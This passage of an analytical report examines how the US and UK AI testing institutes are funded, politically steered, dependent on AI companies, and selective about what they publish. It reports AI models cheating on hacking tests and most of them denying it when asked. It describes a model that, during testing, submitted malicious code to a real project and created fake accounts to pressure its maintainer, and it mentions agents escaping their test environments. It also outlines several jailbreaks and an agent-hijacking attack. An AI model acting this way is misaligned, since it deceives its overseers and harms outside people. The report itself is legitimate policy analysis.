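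On 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations also wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations committee to ask for funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included AI safety groups, universities, a software trade association and the software company Workday. They didn't mention the Mythos announcement, which was made the same month. They referred to potential risks and to protecting the public, but mainly argued that the funding would preserve America's "edge" and support the administration's priorities. These experienced lobbyists apparently thought that a Republican House would be more willing to provide money for competitiveness than because of fear about AI.

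The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, however, calls CAISI's funding "precarious" and argues for a stronger body, citing loss of human control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If Congress eventually provides money in response to that argument, the budget theory will look stronger than it does now.

### How well budget maximization fits

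UK AISI has much more money than CAISI and has published more findings. That the larger budget led to more findings is a simpler explanation than that warnings brought in the money, because an institute with three times the staff can look for more flaws. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But the British government settled UK AISI's budget in June 2025, well before those tests.

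The settlement also allows a rough test of motive, because it runs to 2030. If UK AISI's warnings continued or grew stronger after June 2025, money is unlikely to be the main reason for them. The test is rough because the models were also becoming more capable and DSIT had kept the right to move funds.

The institutes' own budget bids would best test Niskanen's theory, but they are unavailable. UK AISI hasn't published its bid for the 2025 settlement. In the United States, the White House decides what to request, and agencies generally may not lobby in public for more. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $492 million more than President Trump had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ, so the official request is a poor guide to what NIST's scientists wanted.

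Staff may still expect fear of AI to bring the institutes more money in future. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that if "some scary thing happens", Congress might suddenly want to strengthen CAISI. Officials who share this view have an incentive to emphasise danger even though doing so hasn't worked yet.

Warnings may be increasing for the more innocent reason that AI is becoming more dangerous, but this danger has had little visible effect on the budgets governments have adopted. Britain planned to spend less on its institute while models were rapidly improving, and Congress approved the same $10 million for fiscal 2026 as it had two years earlier. Growing danger explains the American proposals of spring 2026 fairly well, since they followed a real advance in hacking ability that Anthropic, not CAISI, had announced.

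Two kinds of cases could separate the theories. In one, a warning proves false but still brings the institute a budget increase, which would favour Niskanen's theory. In the other, a danger brings an increase without any warning from the institute. Mythos could become an example of the second if Congress approves one of the larger sums.

For now, general budget pressure and political priorities explain the figures better than either theory. According to ABC News, some people who follow CAISI hope its recent move closer to the White House will bring it more funding. If they are right, the president's favour may help the centre's budget more than any warning about risk.

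## How the White House and ministers steer the institutes

Events in 2026 suggest that CAISI can't rely on the president's support. It lost two directors between April and July, while officials argued over whether it or the security agencies should test frontier models. According to political control theory, politicians can use dismissals and reporting lines to steer an agency without changing its reports. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from unnamed officials, many of whom had taken a side.

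| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the post of CAISI director | Several news reports; the Commerce Department says he was still joining |
| April | Chris Fall replaces Burns | Commerce Department statement |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The order itself |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on two Anthropic models | Anthropic's statement, and officials' accounts |
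| 20 July | Fall leaves and the head of NIST takes over | Commerce Department spokesperson |
| October | The White House plans to move three CAISI officials | One unnamed White House official |
| November | Staff have reportedly received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### A director removed within days

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration when he was chosen. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic.

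The Commerce Department's version is milder. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department picked Fall, and that an official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk relays a third account, from the Washington Post, in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic, his most recent employer.

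The department didn't cite concern about regulatory capture, though that would have been a respectable reason to hesitate, because Burns would have been judging his former colleagues' models and those of their rivals. He was removed before he could produce any findings, so his removal can't have been a punishment for one. It may still have affected later candidates. Only a few companies build frontier models, and many of the people best qualified to test them have worked at one. If a job at the wrong company can disqualify a director, the pool of candidates is small and depends on which companies the president is quarreling with at the time.

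Fall was a safer choice politically. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

### The contest over who should test

By May three groups were fighting over AI policy, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce Department officials wanted to keep testing in a civilian agency, national security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to do it, and pro-industry aides thought any regulation could slow American companies down. That month the White House had CAISI delete an announcement of new testing agreements. It also told the centre to stay out of meetings between agencies, according to Gold's sources.

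The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for computer security, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Some officials preferred the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and already worked with CAISI. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. These arguments are all serious, but Commerce and the cyber office each favoured an arrangement that suited its own interests, just as the American armed services' estimates of Soviet missiles had suited theirs.

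The administration hadn't agreed on whether to review models before release. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a process "just like an FDA drug", and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, the former AI adviser, quickly played the idea down. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order whose draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. He said he worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

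The order he did sign on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gave important work to other agencies. According to a summary of the main tasks in Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities and decide which models it should cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd's summary lists none of these tasks for CAISI, and he asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA. The classified process he describes covers only hacking, so it wouldn't settle who should test models for loss of control or for their ability to help with biological weapons.

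Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector and had helped get the order signed, which may help explain why the Treasury was chosen for testing AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's office was also losing policy staff, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) attributes the office's low morale partly to misgivings about how it was handling AI.

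### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced offline two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5. The episode is a good test of CAISI's influence because the dispute was partly about the strength of a model's safeguards, which the centre knows how to measure.

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, called Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak the models. The next day Lutnick called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at Trump's direction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so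 it disabled both models for everyone. When Amodei called back to explain what the letter would mean in practice, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic said that before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Transformer adds that CAISI seems to have tested the model again days before it went offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable's release.

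By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak was narrower and essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. Cybersecurity experts later made a similar point in an open letter. But a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered.

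Both sides could be right, because the NSA could confirm that the jailbreak worked without showing that it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from a rival's model. CAISI could have compared the models, but if it did, the comparison didn't prevent the shutdown.

Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. It also repeats Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions, which includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from CAISI. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but his technical meetings with Anthropic began the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence.

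Part of the explanation may be that officials had concerns beyond the jailbreak. One unnamed person cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign customer's alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that it had cut off this customer, a telecoms company, without any such threat. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had destroyed trust. Another source told Axios that, if perfect protection against jailbreaks was impossible, the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". Even an excellent evaluation of the safeguards couldn't have settled a dispute about Chinese access or Anthropic's attitude.

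CAISI apparently had more influence over the terms on which Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were re-released. An unnamed US official told Axios that Anthropic at first wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made further fixes, which the heads of various agencies gradually approved, and both models were back online on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

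When Anthropic relaunched Fable, it gave a more favourable account of CAISI's view than the official had, saying that the centre's researchers had tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still let through the one thing a government wants to block. But both parties had an interest in how CAISI's view was presented, because the official was defending a shutdown and Anthropic was selling a model. The White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so readers couldn't check either account against a report from the centre, and both sides could cite the centre while choosing which of its judgments to mention.

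The episode indicates that the White House may not always push CAISI toward reassurance, because officials treated an American model as more dangerous than its developer and many outside experts thought it was. None of the accounts suggests that officials asked CAISI to make its results more alarming. They had little need to, since they made the first decision largely without CAISI.

### From Fall's resignation to White House reporting

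Fall left less than three weeks after the models returned. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) cited two sources for his resignation, and a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting head of CAISI. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) also describes a resignation, but one congressional letter says Fall was ousted. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because officials who want someone to leave often ask for a resignation, as they reportedly did with Burns. Fall may have left in protest at the centre's treatment, as in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model of officials who quit, but he could equally have had private reasons.

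Raman was already running all of NIST. Because he leads an established agency, he may be better able than a new director to defend the centre, but he has much less time to do it. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Lutnick to ask about the lack of a permanent director. The centre still had none in early November.

Meanwhile, on 4 October, Trump named four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. None came from the Commerce Department. The force has no budget or legal authority and answers to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). One of the four is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump also named AI czar that month. Cairncross's staff had wanted to put Clayton's office in charge of testing.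 Another, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. He is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, as well as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models.

Eight days later Reuters relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. If that is true, the White House was already helping to run CAISI throughout the events of the summer, before the October plan.

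The Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November described a looser arrangement, in which two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, but no official has confirmed either on the record, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee. Congress can question whoever signs an order changing a reporting line, but a request made in conversation may leave no document and no obvious person to question.

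### Softer findings or more influence

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might politicize the centre's work and alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

The Mythos episode gives the optimists some support. CAISI had tested the model, yet seven officials with more power were discussing what to do about it without anyone from the centre. A CAISI scientist working for Cairncross might have told them that afternoon whether other models had the same weakness. The officials might still have ignored the scientist. Anthropic made this technical argument itself, and Fortune (2026) reports that it failed to sway officials. They had good reason to distrust the company's version, so a government scientist making the same point might have been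 more persuasive, but only if the scientist was free to contradict the people in charge.

The choice of supervisors is less encouraging. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross among the officials who ordered the halt. The Standing is a small tracking site, so this is weak evidence about his personal role. But the order came from the administration, and moving the staff closer to the White House would be unlikely to make them freer to resist another one.

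The optimists and the critics could both be right. In June officials had little reason to bend CAISI's findings because they could act without them. If officials start using the findings to decide which models Americans can use, companies and White House aides will have much more reason to care about them. The pressure needn't always favour the industry. A company that has offended the president might get a harsher report than one on good terms with him, even if their models performed equally well.

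### Britain's quieter arrangement

UK AISI already has much of the closeness to power that optimists about CAISI want for it. Before moving to the Cabinet Office, UK AISI was a directorate of the technology department, whose responsibilities included promoting economic growth. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer. The institute also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

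These ties seem to have helped the British institute. Transformer judges that it has more influence across government than CAISI, though neither has regulatory powers. Leung can presumably take a worrying result straight to the prime minister, whereas Fall had to compete with several cabinet members for attention. Britain has had no equivalent of the Burns affair or the order to stop publishing.

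The absence of open conflict is weak evidence that there is no pressure. Weingast and Moran made this point about Congress, which has no need to punish an agency that already does what it wants. Leung's two jobs could also create pressure without open conflict, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the prime minister is about to announce a large investment by an AI company, and the institute finds a serious flaw in that company's new model. An adviser who knows about the announcement might ask for one more round of tests before publishing, and sincerely believe the result needed checking. Someone with no role in Downing Street would be less likely to know about the announcement.

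The British arrangement also gives fewer people a reason to talk to reporters. Much of the evidence about CAISI came out because departments were fighting and officials wanted reporters to hear their side. If the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the cyber office had agreed, outsiders might never have learned that CAISI had to stay out of meetings. The number of damaging stories therefore depends on how much officials disagree as well as how hard they press the testers.

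Even so, outsiders can identify more damage from the open conflict in Washington. CAISI lost at least one director, its public voice and, for a crucial weekend in June, its influence. Most of this damage makes the centre more likely to stay silent, and there is no evidence that it changed a test result. The British arrangement would probably do more to change what testers write, because they keep working with the people whose plans their findings could upset, but no published evidence shows that this has happened. If the institute published a report that embarrassed the prime minister over a policy already announced, and Leung still held both jobs a year later, that would be good evidence that it can resist such pressure.

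## What the institutes owe to the companies they test

Because companies supply their models voluntarily, an institute has no legal remedy if a company delivers one late, leaves out a version the testers wanted or stops cooperating. According to capture theory, this dependence gives testers a reason to go easy on developers. Companies have withheld models or supplied them late several times, but no public evidence shows that a company has used access to change a finding.

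### What the agreements provide

Each American agreement is a memorandum of understanding between one company and the institute. When the first two companies signed, Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda aren't legally binding. The Biden administration had already collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies, but FedScoop noted that the memoranda went further because they let the government review the models themselves.

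NIST wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Developers therefore learn at least some of the results while they can still act on them, and presumably before the public does.

CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, as NIST announced in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which the White House had CAISI delete. NIST said the new terms reflected Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, but didn't say which clauses had changed. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* would say only that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

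The announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI gives the fullest public description of CAISI's access to developers' models. Developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests can take place in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

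NIST didn't state how long testers get with a model. The nearest public figure is in Executive Order 14409, which allows developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The framework with the details is still secret.

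The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain that framework. El-Mallawany (2026) said in a sworn statement for the case, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, that the White House had refused to disclose the framework's contents, its legal basis or which companies had agreed to it, while reportedly acknowledging that it wasn't classified. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

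| Question | Public answer for the American agreements |
|---|---|
| Who signs? | CAISI with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| When do the tests take place? | Before and after release |
| Do testers get models without safeguards? | Often |
| How long do they have? | Not stated; up to 30 days under the separate White House framework |
| Who sees the results first? | Not stated; developers receive feedback and other agencies may take part |
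| What can a company have removed from a report? | Not stated |

The unanswered question of what companies can have removed from the reports matters most for bias. A company could reasonably ask testers to take out trade secrets or instructions for defeating its safeguards. But if it could have anything damaging removed, the published reports would be nearly useless as evidence about that company. NIST hasn't published the text of any memorandum, so readers can't tell which of these rights, if either, the companies have.

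Britain's arrangements are no easier to inspect. The AI Security Institute has announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the company said would cover joint reports and shared access to its models, data and ideas. Joint reports are a sensible way to do research, but the institute and the company both have to accept the wording.

### How dependence could soften a finding

A company can make a report more reassuring just by delivering the model late. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that a team would need three weeks, on average, to find, and that the team is equally likely to find it on any day it is still looking. The chance of finding it within *t* weeks is

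1 − e^(−*t*/3),

or about 28% after one week and 74% after four. Cutting the test from four weeks to one therefore raises the chance of missing the flaw from 26% to 72%, without anybody at the institute bending a result. The report would still be accurate if it stated that testers found no serious flaw in a week, but many readers would forget the last three words. When the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they did warn that they had worked with limited time and resources.

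The threat of losing access could also affect how the institutes write up their results. Suppose officials value publishing a damaging result at 1 and another year of access to the company's models at 10. If publishing would raise the chance of losing that access by more than 10 percentage points, then by that measure they should soften the result or keep it private. They could do this with a clear conscience, because another year of access might help them find worse dangers.

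The companies' leverage is limited, however. The lawyers on Mondaq pointed out that a company that refused to join the American framework would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds. The agreements of May 2026 also reduced each company's leverage over CAISI by increasing the centre's partners from two to five, so losing one would no longer mean losing half.

### Late and refused access

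UK AISI had trouble getting access to models from the beginning. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let it test models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it, so the difficulty was apparently practical and the company could solve it.

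Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and shared it with UK AISI only afterwards, as it confirmed to Time magazine. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the institute had been among the model's outside testers, which was true but didn't address the complaint about timing.

The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was more serious. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September for approved partners only, bypassing the British institute for the first time (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations had received access for testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations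 could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to collaborate closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

The White House's request that American officials test new models first is a better explanation than retaliation for Anthropic withholding its next model from UK AISI. Someone might suspect retaliation because four weeks earlier the institute had published an embarrassing report about the previous version, Mythos 5, and withholding the next model would have been the obvious way to punish it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

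A senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the case of OpenAI's Astra, which UK AISI tested in early September, the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American officials may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer and less uniform than the official implied.

The request also seems to have covered models on general sale. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the models affected included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The institute could presumably test such models as a customer, but it would get access only after launch and with the safeguards on.

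Capture theory doesn't explain this episode well, because a government, not a company, seems to have cut off the access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, had reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer may therefore want to cooperate with British testers but not feel free to. The effect on UK AISI is much the same as if the company had cut off access, but staying on good terms with Anthropic wouldn't have prevented it.

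The British institute kept its access, at least from OpenAI. On 1 December, after the White House had dropped its request, the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled.

### Britain's growth agreement with Anthropic

The British government hopes to benefit commercially from some of the companies its institute tests. In February 2025, it announced a growth agreement with Anthropic alongside the institute's new name. Its Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, arranged the agreement, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. Ministers promised more agreements with other leading AI companies and signed one with OpenAI that July.

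In his statement for the occasion, Dario Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could improve public services, and promised to keep working closely with the institute on research and evaluation. So Anthropic hoped to supply the same government whose scientists were evaluating its models.

The agreement creates a conflict of interest for ministers more than for testers, since the institute doesn't run it. The conflict could still affect testers through their superiors. A minister who has praised Claude as a way to improve public services won't want to announce that it is easy to misuse. Agreements with several companies make favouritism toward Anthropic less likely, but they give ministers a reason to want good news about all of those companies. Nothing published shows that anyone asked the institute for leniency, and its 2026 reports on Anthropic's models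 were not lenient.

### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Several senior figures at both institutes came from AI companies. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit and became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Collin Burns moved directly from Anthropic to CAISI but held the job for only days.

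People also leave for the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

Officials who hope for a job at a company have a reason not to offend it. Elizabeth Kelly's later move to Anthropic fits that worry, but NIST described the same access for OpenAI as for Anthropic, so there is no sign that she gave her future employer easier terms. An official who wants a job might also try to impress the company by finding serious flaws in its models, because its safety teams need people who can do that.

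Former company staff also bring beliefs with them, not all of which lead them to play down risks. Christiano had publicly estimated a substantial chance that AI would lead to catastrophe, so critics who feared he would be biased mostly expected him to exaggerate the risks. A fair check for bias would compare how an institute describes its senior staff's former employers and their rivals after the same test. In July 2026 UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked, which leaves little room for favouring one company over another.

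### Evidence against capture

CAISI and UK AISI have both found flaws that companies then fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits their joint work with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and combined them with agent hijacking to take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that led it to redesign a safeguard instead of patching it.

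These cases show that the testers are competent, but they are weaker evidence of independence, because a company is usually glad to hear about a flaw privately and announce the fix itself. NIST even described the work as assistance to American developers. An institute gives stronger evidence of independence when it publishes something the company would rather have kept quiet.

The British report on Mythos 5 comes closer to that. Testers asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created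 fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute said no real-world harm resulted, but it named failures of the model's alignment as a contributing cause of the incident, a conclusion that a captured tester would probably have avoided.

The incident is an imperfect test, though, because UK AISI also had to explain its own conduct. Anthropic pointed out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. The institute had some reason to emphasise the model's behaviour, as Anthropic did to emphasise the test's design. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in October, so readers can weigh one against the other.

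Testing also continued in Washington, though the companies could easily have let it lapse. Early in Trump's second term, observers expected the American institute to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, according to Axios. Trump had revoked the order that created it, and its agreements with the companies weren't binding. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless kept supplying models and later accepted new terms. They had also joined Google and Microsoft in signing an October 2024 letter in which more than 60 organisations urged Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. This is good evidence that developers valued the institute, though it doesn't settle whether they valued it for being strict.

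### Why a company might want a tester without powers

Government testing appeals to companies partly because it offers the kind of endorsement that Olney saw in the railway commission. When Microsoft signed its agreement in 2026, it wrote that such arrangements were essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI. Government testers also don't charge for their work, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a company can't easily get elsewhere.

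The companies may also have agreed to testing partly to head off binding laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the first American agreements came amid a push for regulation, including a controversial California bill. OpenAI opposed the bill, and in a statement quoted by SC Magazine, Sam Altman welcomed his company's agreement and said it was important that testing "happens at the national level". California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, though he had many other reasons to. This motive fits Anthropic less well, because it signed the same kind of agreement after telling the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

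The export controls of June 2026 gave companies another reason to want a respected tester. A company in Anthropic's position would benefit if officials felt they had to consult a government laboratory. According to a legal analysis cited by El-Mallawany, Amodei had urged the government to base any power over releases on "third-party assessment", with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

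Amodei was describing conditions for a binding power, whereas Altman had asked Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval. OpenAI's position is consistent with wanting a respected tester that has no binding powers, but also with a sincere belief that licensing would slow useful work. If Congress ever proposed letting CAISI demand a model and publish the results over the developer's objection, OpenAI's response would help show which explanation is right.

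## Which test results are published and which are withheld

CAISI can publish its test results under existing law, but it has made few of them public. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published six reports on particular models. The choice of which six to publish could mislead readers even if every number in the reports is right.

### From full report to silence

A technical report is the most informative way to release a result. In December 2024, the American institute (then US AISI, now CAISI) and its British counterpart published one on o1, an OpenAI model they had tested before its release. They had tested an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so o1's scores might be too low.

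The institutes reported one of their main results in two ways. The American team gave each model ten tries at each of 40 public hacking challenges. If one success in ten tries counts as a solution, o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%. If every try counts separately, the figures are 35% and 30%, so o1's lead falls from 10 percentage points to 5. The institutes' list of main findings gives only the first pair of figures, which shows the larger lead.

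In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, along with a technical report describing the methods. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, their joint web post of July 2026, summarizes preliminary results for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In it, Kimi K3 completes an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" average 28.5. That average doesn't show how far apart the American companies are. Two models could average 28.5 by reaching 28 and 29 steps, or 25 and 32.

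Some results appear only in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. The cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI but not CAISI, and Transformer took this as a sign that the British institute is better at finding vulnerabilities. That may be right, but developers write the cards, and they may have left out CAISI's findings, possibly at CAISI's request.

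Testers can also advise the developer privately. They gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published them four weeks later. Outsiders would probably never have known about the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent if OpenAI and NIST had not chosen to describe them after OpenAI fixed them.

Test results can be shared in classified briefings, since the agreements of May 2026 and Executive Order 14409 both provide for classified tests, but outsiders can't identify a particular briefing.

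Finally, the testers may publish nothing. They may disclose that they are withholding results, as the UK and US institutes did in 2024 when they wrote of the biology tests that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The US institute published its own biology results on the same model. More often, withheld results go unmentioned, and readers can't tell that they exist.

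### The unpublished red-teaming study

One unpublished result became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. At a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes how the organisers picked the attackers from the 30 highest scorers in an online exercise that had enrolled 457 people. Two teams then tried to make products from four companies cause six kinds of harm, taken from a NIST list of generative AI risks. The teams also judged whether the list was useful for this kind of work.

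The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes a Wired investigation into a study whose participants found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards. For example, they got Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

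NIST never published the finished report. Several people told Wired that the agency held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's dislike of diversity programmes. But a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so all accounts of their motives come from unnamed people.

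If those people are right, NIST suppressed the study before the Trump administration took office, without needing an order, because officials guessed that the new administration would want them to. They may have guessed wrong, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of testing, although it also told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its list of risks.

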